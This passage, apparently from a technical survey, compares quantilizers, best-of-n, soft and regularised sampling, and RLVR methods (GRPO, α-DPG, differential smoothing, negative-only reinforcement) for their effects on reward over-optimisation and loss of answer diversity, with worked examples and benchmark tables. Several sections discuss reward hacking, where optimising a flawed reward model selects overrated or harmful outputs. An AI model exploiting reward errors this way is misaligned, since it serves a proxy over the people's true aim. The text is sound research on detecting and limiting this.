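Carey tested the idea in three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the base. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, while the true aim was to travel without falling. In all three tasks, reinforcement learning agents scored high but performed poorly on the true aim, and quantilizers did better. Quantilizers did substantially better than imitating all the demonstrations only in the hopping task, and only when they learned from the top 1% of demonstrations. In the other two tasks they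 did somewhat worse than imitation, even though one of these, a pinball game, was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the rule in the theorem.

A language model can supply the base distribution, but the bound is then only as reassuring as the model. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an undated online essay, argues that quantilizing such a model adds little, because a mild quantilizer is barely more capable than the model itself, while a strict one draws on the unusual outputs that there is least reason to trust. One reply agrees but says the proper comparison is with a maximiser that has no trusted base.

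### What happens when the score is wrong

Suppose that a reward model ranks most outputs correctly but wrongly gives its highest scores to one output in 1,000. Best-of-n returns one of these overrated outputs whenever its batch contains one, which happens 0.4% of the time with 4 draws, 1.6% with 16, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. A filter that passes the top quarter returns one 0.4% of the time, however many outputs it draws, because it passes outputs in proportion to their base probability. A stricter threshold raises that rate to 10% if the filter passes only the top 1%, and to 100% if it passes only the top 0.1%.

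*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave an early systematic account of this effect. It used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges to label the data for training weaker proxy models. Optimising against a proxy, whether by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, eventually lowered the gold-standard score. As KL divergence increased, reinforcement learning improved and over-optimised the outputs more slowly than best-of-n did. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation but over-optimised by similar amounts.

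The number of draws beyond which best-of-n hurts performance depends on the reward model. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the preference labels were wrong, roughly the level of disagreement among real annotators. Performance fell beyond 16 draws. In Jinnai and colleagues' own tests with little training data for the reward model, it fell beyond 32.

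The distribution of the errors matters as well as their average size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that optimising a flawed measure can become counterproductive when the gap between the measure and the true goal is long-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not extremely rare. An exceptionally high score is then more likely to reflect a large error than exceptional quality.

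Theorists disagree about how serious a problem this is for best-of-n. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang and colleagues assume that the reward model's mean squared error is small on the base model's outputs. They construct cases in which the loss in true reward is at least proportional to √n times the typical error, so quadrupling the draws doubles this minimum loss. They propose a more complicated, regularised method whose loss does not grow in this way.

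In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reply that developers usually train and evaluate reward models on pairwise comparisons, so win rate is a more natural measure than average reward. They measure the reward model's error by how often it misranks two outputs from the base model. Their upper bound on the loss has one term that grows in proportion to both n and this error, and another that shrinks as more draws make good outputs easier to find. When n is tuned to balance these terms, best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

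The disagreement is about how much a rare, very bad output should count. Under win rate, a disastrous answer counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly inferior one. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that, for this reason, the constructions in which best-of-n scores poorly on average reward hardly affect their result. Their theorem is good evidence for best-of-n in ordinary chat, where answers differ moderately in quality, but weaker evidence where a single bad output could do serious damage.

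### Procedures between filtering and best-of-n

Sriraman and Block also propose a method whose performance does not fall as the number of draws rises. It draws N outputs and picks one at random from the top N/M, rounded up, where M sets the strictness. As N grows, the result approaches a random draw from the top 1/M of the base distribution, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

When N equals M, this method is best-of-n. With M = 4, four draws give best-of-4, while 40 draws give a random choice among the best ten, which is close to the top-quarter filter. M controls how selective the method is, and N controls only how accurately it reaches that level. In the five-answer example, with 16 draws and M = 2, the method picks at random from the best eight. It returns B about half the time and A about 10% of the time, whereas best-of-16 almost never returns A.

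Soft best-of-n chooses randomly among n outputs, with weights proportional to exp(r/λ), instead of applying a cut-off. This limits the effect of overrated outputs if rewards have a ceiling. Suppose 99.9% of outputs have a reward of 0.5, and the other 0.1% wrongly have a reward of 1. With λ = 0.12, the overrated outputs' share approaches 6% as n grows, compared with 100% under ordinary best-of-n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses soft best-of-n for this finer control. However, soft best-of-n still changes the proportions among acceptable answers.

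Jinnai and colleagues take another approach, which favours typical outputs. Their method returns whichever of n draws has the highest value of

$$r(y) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U(y, y_i),$$

where U measures the similarity in meaning between two outputs. An output that earns a high reward by being strange loses points for being unlike the others in the batch. With β = 0 this is best-of-n, and with a very large β it returns the most central output whatever its reward.

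The new method uses similarity instead of KL divergence because KL is hard to estimate from a small batch. Estimates from 128 answers to one question ranged from 627 to 5,870. KL also treats "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." as entirely different outputs. In experiments, the new method outperformed best-of-n across a wide range of settings. The reward models tested had rank correlations of only 0.32 to 0.40 with a stronger reference model, so there was plenty of error to correct. The best value of β varied from 0.05 to 20 between reward models and datasets, so a developer has to tune it.

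This kind of regularisation keeps each answer near the centre of the base distribution but does not preserve the distribution's spread. In the Python example from the first section, a large β would probably return a loop nearly every time, because loops are the most common approach. It would penalise a correct recursive function for being unusual, just as it would a strange, overrated answer.

Developers can also filter the outputs and then choose among those that pass. Choosing at random gives the filtered distribution. If a reward model picks the best one, it can no longer select an answer that fails the check, but it narrows the outputs again. Removing H and then taking the best of four acceptable answers returns B 73% of the time, compared with 68% for best-of-4 without the filter.

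### Sampling cost

| Procedure | Draws per answer | Largest increase in any output's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, redrawing after failures | 1/Z on average | 1/Z |
| Filter on the top fraction q | 1/q on average | 1/q |
| Random pick from the top N/M of N draws | N, at least M | M |
| Best-of-n | n | n |
| Soft best-of-n | n | less than n |
| Best-of-n favouring typical outputs | n, plus similarity comparisons | n |
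| Filter, then best of k survivors | k/Z on average | k/Z |

The number of draws a filter needs varies widely. With Z = 0.01 it averages 100, but about one answer in twenty takes 300 or more. Best-of-n always takes n draws and can generate them all at once. The top-fraction filter in the table also requires knowing in advance what score marks the top fraction for each prompt, and estimating that score takes further draws.

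The computation a filter needs grows quickly as the filter gets stricter. Keeping the top 1% of outputs instead of the top 10% takes ten times as many draws but raises the average percentile only from 0.95 to 0.995. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that using a larger model or training it for longer would probably be a better use of the computation.

The number of draws soft best-of-n needs to approximate the KL-regularised solution depends on λ. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence from that solution to the distribution the procedure actually samples from is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. This bound guarantees a divergence below 0.01 nats with about 140 draws at λ = 0.5, but takes roughly 100,000 at λ = 0.12 because it allows for the worst possible arrangement of rewards. A tighter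 bound in the same paper uses the actual spread of the rewards, and gives about 120 draws for the five-answer example at λ = 0.12.

Comparing every pair of outputs adds computation that grows with the square of the batch size. The 128 answers that Jinnai and colleagues drew for each prompt form 8,128 pairs. But each comparison takes little compute because the program embeds each answer only once.

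## Why does reward training lose diversity that a filter would keep?

In theory, training a model on a verifier's verdicts should give the same result as a filter without the repeated sampling. As the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, the ideal solution of RLVR approaches the filtered target. The model would produce failed draws only during training. It would keep all its correct answers in their original proportions, so its pass@k could not fall for any k.

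Trained models do not behave this way. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with RLVR-trained versions of the same models. Its mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. The trained versions were trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Both versions answered the same prompts, without worked examples, at the same temperature.

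The reward-trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks when each had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts at each. Two models known for strong results on a hard competition exam began nearly 30% ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind as the number of attempts grew. In one training run, the share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose steadily while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

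Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, since a base model given many attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind every correct answer to the hardest school-level problems each model had solved (success rate below 5%). The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. Guessing therefore explains little of the base model's coverage on these problems, and even less in programming, where an answer must pass every unit test.

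Pass@k does not measure variety among correct answers, so the crossover means that correct answers as a group became rarer on some problems. This is a worse loss than a preference for one correct answer over others. Narrowing can cause it indirectly. If training makes a model rely on the methods that succeed most often, the model may stop using the unusual method that a new problem requires.

The number of attempts the base model needs to pull ahead varies widely. It was about 16 in a theorem-proving experiment described below, and between 2,048 and 3,072 in a comparison in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model's existing solutions easier to sample but adds no new ones. That broader conclusion is disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning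 Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

### Reverse and forward KL

One explanation is that reward training measures the model's distance from the target with reverse KL, the divergence from the model to the target. Reverse KL is large when the model produces outputs that the target excludes, but it can stay small when the model misses some of the target's modes. Forward KL, the divergence from the target to the model, is large when the model gives too little probability to something the target contains.

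In the five-answer example, the base model can produce every answer in the filtered target, but it also produces the harmful answer H a tenth of the time. Its forward KL is therefore only 0.11 nats, but its reverse KL is infinite. A model that always answers B has an infinite forward KL, because it never produces A, C or D, and a reverse KL of 1.28 nats.

RLHF and RLVR with a KL penalty both minimise the reverse KL divergence from the model to the ideal solution, p_β. As derived earlier, their objective equals β log Z_β − β KL(q‖p_β), so raising it lowers the divergence. Kruszewski and colleagues, who reproduce this result from earlier work by Korbak and colleagues, argue that filtering gives the right target but reverse KL leads training to cover only part of it, which explains the lost diversity. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that reverse KL reinforces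 the first high-reward answer that training finds, and the model stops exploring alternatives.

The direction of the divergence can explain the lost diversity only if the model cannot match the target or if training stops early. Otherwise, the model would end with the same distribution under either divergence, because both are zero when the model matches the target exactly.

When the penalty is weak, getting the proportions right also has little effect on the objective. Suppose β is 0.001 and the rewards are pass/fail. Always answering B lowers the objective by only 0.0013 compared with the ideal solution. A model with perfect proportions would lose the same amount by failing once in about 780 answers, so almost any gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of three of the four correct answers. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty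 to improve learning, which removes even this small incentive.

Reverse KL can also help a model keep skills outside the trained task. Lambert compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which minimises forward KL to a set of example answers. Fine-tuning may draw probability away from what the model already knew in order to cover those examples, while reinforcement learning can shift one mode towards high reward and leave the others alone. A model can keep its other skills this way and still lose variety in its answers to the trained task.

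### Penalties and targets

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, dispute the usual reading of the two directions of KL divergence. A developer can use either direction to fit a model to a fixed target. In reinforcement learning, though, the KL term penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, and changing its direction changes the target. Mode coverage then depends mainly on the penalty's strength and how the rewards compare with the base probabilities.

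A forward penalty illustrates the point. The distribution that maximises average reward minus β KL(p‖q) is

$$q(y) = \frac{\beta\,p(y)}{\lambda - r(y)},$$

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the graded rewards of the five-answer example and β = 0.02, this solution gives B 94% of the probability. The reverse penalty gives B 99.7% at the same β, so the forward penalty leaves more for the alternatives, but both solutions are dominated by one answer. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that the gradient under a forward penalty is not the gradient of a forward KL to any such target, so the intuition about covering modes doesn't carry over.

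Preserving entropy with a forward penalty can also reduce accuracy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse penalties on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and found that the reverse penalty worked better for mathematics. It suggests this happened because the forward penalty kept entropy higher than was useful.

GX-Chen and colleagues trace mode collapse to two properties of the ideal solution. A difference in reward between two outputs changes their odds exponentially. At β = 0.001, an advantage of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. When two outputs have equal rewards, their odds stay the same as in the base model, so a rare correct answer stays rare compared with a common one.

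The ideal solution to reward training leaves the odds between correct answers unchanged, but so does a filter, so unchanged odds cannot explain why reward training loses diversity that a filter would keep. They are a good reason to want a flatter target when the base model strongly favors some correct answers over others, and GX-Chen and colleagues propose a change to the rewards that provides one. But the ideal solution would still make every correct answer at least as likely as it was in the base model, so it cannot explain why a trained model falls below its base.

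### Training towards the filtered target

Kruszewski and colleagues tested their explanation by keeping the filtered target and changing the divergence. Their method, α-DPG, uses a family of divergences that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL as α approaches 1. DPG stands for distributional policy gradient, an older method for training a model to match a chosen distribution. In the theorem-proving experiment, each update works as follows:

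1. The model writes four proofs of a theorem, and the proof assistant Lean checks them.
2. The program estimates the acceptance rate Z. It divides each correct proof's probability under the base model by its probability under the current model, and averages the results over all four proofs, counting incorrect ones as zero.
3. It uses Z to compute g(y), the proof's probability under the filtered target, and compares this with π(y), its probability under the current model. The reward is

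$$R(y) = \min\left\{\left(\frac{g(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,\; 10\right\}.$$

4. It subtracts the average reward of the other three proofs and raises or lowers the proof's probability accordingly.

An incorrect proof has g(y) = 0 and so always gets −1. The reward for a correct one depends on whether the model already produces it too often or too rarely. Suppose that training has pushed B up to 80% in the five-answer example and D down to 1%:

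| Answer | Filtered target | Current model | Reward at α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.278 | 0.80 | −0.65 | −0.55 | −0.001 |
| D | 0.111 | 0.01 | 10 | 5.1 | 0.002 |
| H | 0 | above 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

At α = 0 or 0.25, the reward pushes B back down and D back up. At α = 0.999, the two correct answers get almost the same reward, and training amounts to raising the pass rate. Kruszewski and colleagues prove more generally that, for α close enough to 1, the model with the higher pass rate always has the lower divergence from the target, however narrow its range of correct answers is.

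Their example has three possible outputs, of which the first and third are correct and equally likely under the target. One model spreads its probability almost evenly across the three (0.33, 0.34 and 0.33), and another puts most of it on the third (0.01, 0.10 and 0.89). At α = 0, the first model is closer to the target, with a divergence of 0.42 against 1.67. At α = 0.99, the second model is closer, with a divergence of 10.6 against 34.1.

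The experiment started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs. The data were 10,000 solvable problems, with 200 held out for testing. Each method trained the model for 200 steps of 512 proofs each. The base model and each trained model then wrote 256 proofs of every test problem. The table also gives the entropy of the tactics, the commands that make up a Lean proof.

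| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Tactic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55.3 | 86.5 | 2.81 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 1.64 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 2.67 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 2.64 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 2.65 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 2.34 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 1.57 |

GRPO without a penalty reproduced the pattern that Yue and colleagues found. With one attempt per problem, it solved far more problems than the base model, but the base model passed it at about 16 attempts. With 256 attempts, GRPO solved 162 of the 200 problems and the base model solved 173. The model with α = 0.25 had the best coverage, solving 177, and it also succeeded more often than the base model on a single attempt.

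GRPO and α-DPG with α = 0.999 made many problems of medium difficulty easy, but they lost coverage of many hard ones, finding no correct proof in 256 attempts. With α = 0.25, only three problems became unsolvable in this sense. On one theorem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts, and that proof was already highly probable under the base model.

The models with better coverage also failed more often. At α = 0.25, 38% of single attempts failed, compared with 28% at α = 0.999. None of the models came close to the filtered target. On its first attempt, that target would prove every theorem the base model is able to prove, so its pass@1 would be at least 86.5%. A filter can use Lean to check proofs of a new theorem before returning one, while a trained model can use only what it learned from other theorems.

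The evidence comes from one task and one base model, and the method covers only four more problems than the base model. The method is also unstable when α is about 0.5 or lower without a cap on the rewards, set here at 10. The cap limits how strongly training can restore a correct answer that has become very rare, so the runs with low α minimise only an approximation of the intended divergence.

### Correct answers that training never samples

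Reward training may also lose diversity because it draws a limited number of answers. A correct answer earns a reward only if the model produces it. With four draws per problem, a correct method with a 1% probability is missing from 96% of batches.

Gai and colleagues derive two propositions from a simplified version of this process. The developer samples a set of answers from the base model and gives the correct ones a reward of 1. Every other answer gets 0, including correct answers that were not sampled. The model then moves to the ideal solution for these estimated rewards under a KL penalty.

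The first, which they call selection bias, is that training is more likely to raise the probability of correct answers that are already more probable under the base model. In the five-answer example, a batch of 16 draws misses A about once in 3,500 times but misses D 19% of the time. If a batch contains A, B and C but not D, the estimated rewards put D in the same category as the harmful answer. At β = 0.2, D's probability then falls from 10% to 0.08%. If training repeats this process, D is even less likely to be sampled in the next round.

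The second proposition, reinforcement bias, assumes that the sample has found every correct answer. Each correct answer's probability then increases in proportion to its base probability, which leaves the odds between correct answers unchanged. With pass/fail rewards and β close to zero, A rises from 0.400 to 0.444 and D from 0.100 to 0.111, so A is still four times as common as D, just as it is after filtering. Gai and colleagues present reinforcement bias as a second cause of narrowing because common answers get larger increases, but in this model all of the narrowing among correct answers comes from the ones that the sample missed.

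### Differential smoothing

Gai and colleagues' remedy, differential smoothing, gives rarer correct answers a higher reward. If p(y) is an answer's base probability, the new reward is

$$\tilde r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 - \gamma_p \log p(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct,} \\ \gamma_n \log p(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is incorrect.}\end{cases}$$

The logarithm of a probability is negative, so rarer correct answers earn a larger bonus and rarer incorrect answers incur a larger penalty. The penalty concentrates the remaining failures on the most common mistakes, and the aim is to have variety only among correct answers.

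Under a KL penalty, the ideal solution makes each correct answer's probability proportional to p(y) raised to the power 1 − γ_p/β. If γ_p is half of β, the probability is proportional to the square root of p(y), so A would be twice as common as D instead of four times. If γ_p equals β, all correct answers become equally likely, and if γ_p is larger, the rarest become the most common. Differential smoothing is therefore designed to give a flatter distribution than a filter would, which can offset the losses from missed samples but does not restore the original proportions.

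The practical version, DS-GRPO, adds these terms to GRPO's updates and uses a recent copy of the model in place of the base. Gai and colleagues tested it on Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target, and on five mathematics benchmarks. On Countdown, it raised pass@k by about 4% over GRPO at every k. In mathematics, the gains were 0.2% to 2.9% at one attempt and 0.5% to 6.7% at 64. They also measured both methods against the base model:

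| Change in pass@k from the base model | k = 1 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 | k = 2,048 | k = 3,072 | k = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +9.5 | +10.3 | +5.1 | +0.7 | −1.4 | −3.8 |
| DS-GRPO | +12.7 | +9.8 | +6.8 | +4.0 | +2.7 | +1.6 |

DS-GRPO stayed ahead of the base model even with 8,192 attempts, although GRPO did slightly better than DS-GRPO at 128. This is good evidence that favouring rare correct answers can prevent the crossover. The theoretical comparison is weaker. Gai and colleagues state a theorem that differential smoothing can match or beat a general entropy bonus on both correctness and diversity. But they define their diversity measure so that a smaller value means more diversity, and the published inequality for diversity is the wrong way round under that definition.

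The value of extra variety also depends on the task. Gai and colleagues added an entropy bonus to all answers, correct or not. This raised pass@8 by 3.4% on Countdown but lowered it by 6% on mathematics problems and 9% on logic puzzles. They found an average of 15.7 distinct correct solutions per problem on Countdown, 3.7 on the mathematics problems and 1.5 on the logic puzzles.

### Does maximising expected reward favour one answer?

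Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that collapse would happen even with perfect sampling. They study a model that chooses directly among a fixed set of outcomes. The model has one adjustable number per outcome, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, so there is no sampling noise.

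Let p_i be the probability of outcome i, and let a_i be its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. The gradient for outcome i's number is p_i a_i, so the odds between two outcomes change according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

If both outcomes are correct, they have the same advantage, and the right-hand side becomes (p_i − p_j)a. As long as some answers still fail, a is positive, so the more common outcome increases its lead. The wider gap then makes the next change larger, which Sinha and colleagues describe as a rich-get-richer loop.

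Applying the equation to the five-answer example, with pass/fail rewards and no KL penalty, gives these results:

| | Base | Filtered target | When 1% of answers fail | When 0.1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| H | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

By the time failures have fallen to 1%, B, C and D are all rarer than they were in the base model, even though each earned the full reward throughout training. The narrowing slows as failures disappear, because a equals the failure rate. But reducing failures from 1% to 0.1% takes nearly ten times as much training as reducing them to 1%, so much of the diversity is lost in pursuing the last small gains in accuracy.

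The calculation supports Sinha and colleagues' mechanism, but not their claim that the objective alone is responsible. Expected reward is the same for every distribution over correct answers, so the objective doesn't favor any of them. Training favors some over others because of the factor p_i in the gradient, which comes from using a softmax and ordinary gradient ascent. An update that changed each log-probability in proportion to the advantage alone would leave the odds between equally good answers unchanged. So would the rule in Sinha and colleagues' abstract, where the log-odds change in proportion to the difference in rewards, but their theorem gives a different rule that doesn't keep those odds fixed.

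Sinha and colleagues also claim that the equation holds regardless of KL regularisation. But a KL penalty adds a term to the gradient and changes where training ends. As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* notes, the penalised objective is strictly concave, so it has a single best solution. With pass/fail rewards, that solution keeps the correct answers in the same proportions as the base model. The rich-get-richer effect can still reduce diversity before training reaches that solution, particularly when the penalty is weak. Elsewhere in the paper, they make the more modest claim that the penalty opposes collapse and needs careful tuning.

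Their correction divides each reward by the outcome's current frequency, which cancels the factor p_i. Training can then settle where probabilities are proportional to rewards. With pass/fail rewards, all correct outcomes become equally likely at that point, so the target distribution is also flatter than the one a filter gives. In a test on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO concentrated on one region despite an entropy bonus, while the corrected version covered all four. The corrected version's distance from the intended distribution was about a tenth of GRPO's. On a four-dimensional grid, the correction reduced this distance much less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

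Unlike this idealised chooser, a language model generates text token by token and uses the same weights for every prompt. The equation shows that narrowing can occur without sampling noise, but it cannot predict how much narrowing a real training run will produce.

### What the evidence separates

The Lean results rule out the target as the main cause. Two α-DPG runs, with α set to 0.25 and 0.999, used the same filtered target, base model and data, yet one solved 177 problems and the other 163. Limited sampling alone can't explain the difference either, because both runs drew four proofs per theorem. The difference came from how much extra reward correct proofs got during training when they had become too rare.

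It is less certain that this supports the explanation based on reverse and forward KL. GRPO with a strong penalty was designed to minimise a reverse KL, yet it solved 174 problems and had about the same tactic entropy as α-DPG at 0.25. Staying close to the base model seems to matter more than the direction of the divergence. At β = 0.1, the ideal solution would fail less than once in 200 attempts even on a theorem that the base model proves only 1% of the time, but the trained model failed 39% of the time overall. It was still far from its target, so the target does little to explain why it kept its diversity.

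The comparison is also less clear-cut than it seems, because programs only estimate the KL penalty from sampled tokens. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show that the estimate GRPO usually adds to its loss has the right average value but a biased gradient, so training does not optimise the intended reverse-KL objective. That gradient is the one a forward KL from the base model would give for each next token, in contexts written by the trained model. If the Lean run used the usual estimate, its strong penalty was already partly a forward KL penalty.

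Kruszewski and colleagues don't settle whether the divergence matters because it changes the path of training or because a model of limited capacity has a different best solution under each divergence. They suggest starting with a low α and raising it gradually. If the final model kept more diversity than one trained at a high α throughout, the difference would be due to the path of training.

The experiments also do not separate the effect of missed samples from that of the rich-get-richer gradient. Both favour answers that were already common, and rewarding rare correct answers counteracts both. Drawing many more answers per problem would help tell them apart, because it would reduce the losses from missed samples but leave the exact gradient unchanged. Repeating the training with different random seeds would also help. When several correct answers start out almost equally common, sampling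 luck should sometimes change which one wins, while the exact gradient always favours the one that began slightly ahead.

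## Does penalising only bad outputs preserve diversity?

A filter removes answers that fail and leaves the rest unchanged. The closest counterpart in training is to lower the probability of incorrect answers without rewarding correct ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They split RLVR into rewarding correct answers and penalising incorrect ones, then trained models on each half separately.

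Positive sample reinforcement raises the probability of the correct answers that the model samples and ignores the incorrect ones. Negative sample reinforcement lowers the probability of the incorrect answers and ignores the correct ones. If π(y) is the model's current probability of answer y, the two losses that training minimises are

$$L_{\text{pos}} = -\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi(y), \qquad L_{\text{neg}} = \sum_{y\ \text{incorrect}} \pi(y).$$

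Added together, they give the ordinary RLVR loss with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one.

### One update to one token

A language model computes a logit, or raw score, for each possible next token, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose that the model sampled token y as part of an answer with reward R. Zhu and colleagues show that training changes the logit of each token v in proportion to

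$$\Delta z_v = \begin{cases} R\,\pi_y(1-\pi_y) & \text{if } v = y, \\ -R\,\pi_y\,\pi_v & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the answer was correct, the sampled token's logit rises and all other logits fall, including those of tokens that would also have led to a correct answer. If the answer was wrong, the sampled token's logit falls and the others rise in proportion to their current probabilities.

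Suppose a model is solving x² = 5x, and its next token determines the method. "Divide" (both sides by x) has a probability of 0.50 and is wrong because it loses the solution x = 0. "Factor" has 0.30 and "Apply" (the quadratic formula) has 0.15, and both work. We treat the remaining 0.05 as a single acceptable token. With a step size of 1, penalising "Divide" lowers its logit by 0.25 and raises the logits of "Factor" and "Apply" by 0.15 and 0.075.

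| | Before | Penalise "Divide" | Reward "Factor" | Exact filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide (wrong) | 0.500 | 0.410 | 0.433 | 0 |
| Factor | 0.300 | 0.367 | 0.373 | 0.600 |
| Apply | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.144 | 0.300 |
| Other | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| Odds of "Factor" to "Apply" | 2.00 | 2.16 | 2.58 | 2.00 |

The penalty makes both good methods more likely and barely changes the odds between them. Rewarding "Factor" makes "Apply" less likely, even though "Apply" is also correct. A single negative update is therefore much closer to filtering than a single positive update is, but it still favours whichever alternative was already more likely.

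Zhu and colleagues contrast this with an entropy bonus, a common way to keep outputs varied. The bonus raises the logits of unlikely tokens and lowers those of likely ones, whether or not they are correct. In this example, one step would reduce the odds of "Factor" over "Apply" to 1.82, but it would also increase the share of the leftover tokens, which in a real vocabulary are mostly nonsense.

### Many updates

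A filter removes "Divide" completely, while one negative update leaves it at 41%. Further small steps along the same gradient would make "Factor" about 3.6 times as likely as "Apply" by the time "Divide" had fallen to 10%, and about 9.3 times as likely by the time it had fallen to 1%. At that point "Factor" would have 88% of the probability and "Apply" 9%, compared with 60% and 30% under the filter. Penalising only failures therefore does not prevent the rich-get-richer effect described in the previous section.

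With exact gradients, the two halves of RLVR would have identical effects. The probabilities of correct and incorrect answers add up to 1, so the two losses differ only by a constant. In the example, rewarding "Factor" moves the odds to 2.58, but rewarding "Apply" lowers them to 1.68. Adding the updates for all the acceptable tokens gives odds of 2.16, the same as penalising "Divide".

The two halves differ in practice because training uses a small sample of answers. Suppose the model already solves a problem every time. Positive-only training still reinforces whichever correct answers are in the sample. These updates cancel out on average, but an answer that gains probability by chance keeps it, and after many updates one answer tends to have nearly all the probability. Negative-only training makes no update on this problem. Neither does GRPO, because no answer scores above its group's average.

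The effects reverse on a problem that the model never solves. Positive-only training makes no update, while negative-only training lowers the probability of whatever the model sampled, with no evidence that the alternatives are better. Which kind of training does more damage should therefore depend on how often the model succeeds.

### The experiment on mathematics problems

Zhu and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, sampling eight answers (rollouts) to each prompt. They compared the two halves against GRPO and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older algorithm in which a second network predicts the expected reward. Each version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B then generated 256 answers to every test problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

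| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC23 pass@1 | AMC23 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Positive only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

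On MATH, negative-only training raised the single-attempt score by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO did, without lowering the score at 256 attempts. The positive-only model scored higher than the base model with one or two attempts but fell below it at four, and the GRPO model fell below it at 16. The negative-only model never scored below the base model on any of the three benchmarks, at any number of attempts tested.

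On AIME 2025, a competition exam with only 30 problems, the negative-only model solved 16 within 256 attempts, the base model 14 and the positive-only model 13. With so few problems, this benchmark alone is weak evidence of which method has the best coverage. The MATH results are stronger evidence, and the effect is in the direction the theory predicts. But the negative-only model still failed on 24% of single attempts at MATH, so it is well short of the filtered target.

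The second model, Qwen3-4B, can answer either directly or after a long stretch of "thinking". Zhu and colleagues trained it in the direct mode to see which methods would bring out abilities it already had in thinking mode. In thinking mode, the untrained model scored 94.5% on MATH with one attempt and 97.8% with 64. Negative-only training, which removes the positive half of GRPO, raised the direct mode to 94.0% and 98.0%, almost the same as GRPO's 93.9% and 98.2%. Positive-only training, which removes the negative half, brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

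### Entropy and variety

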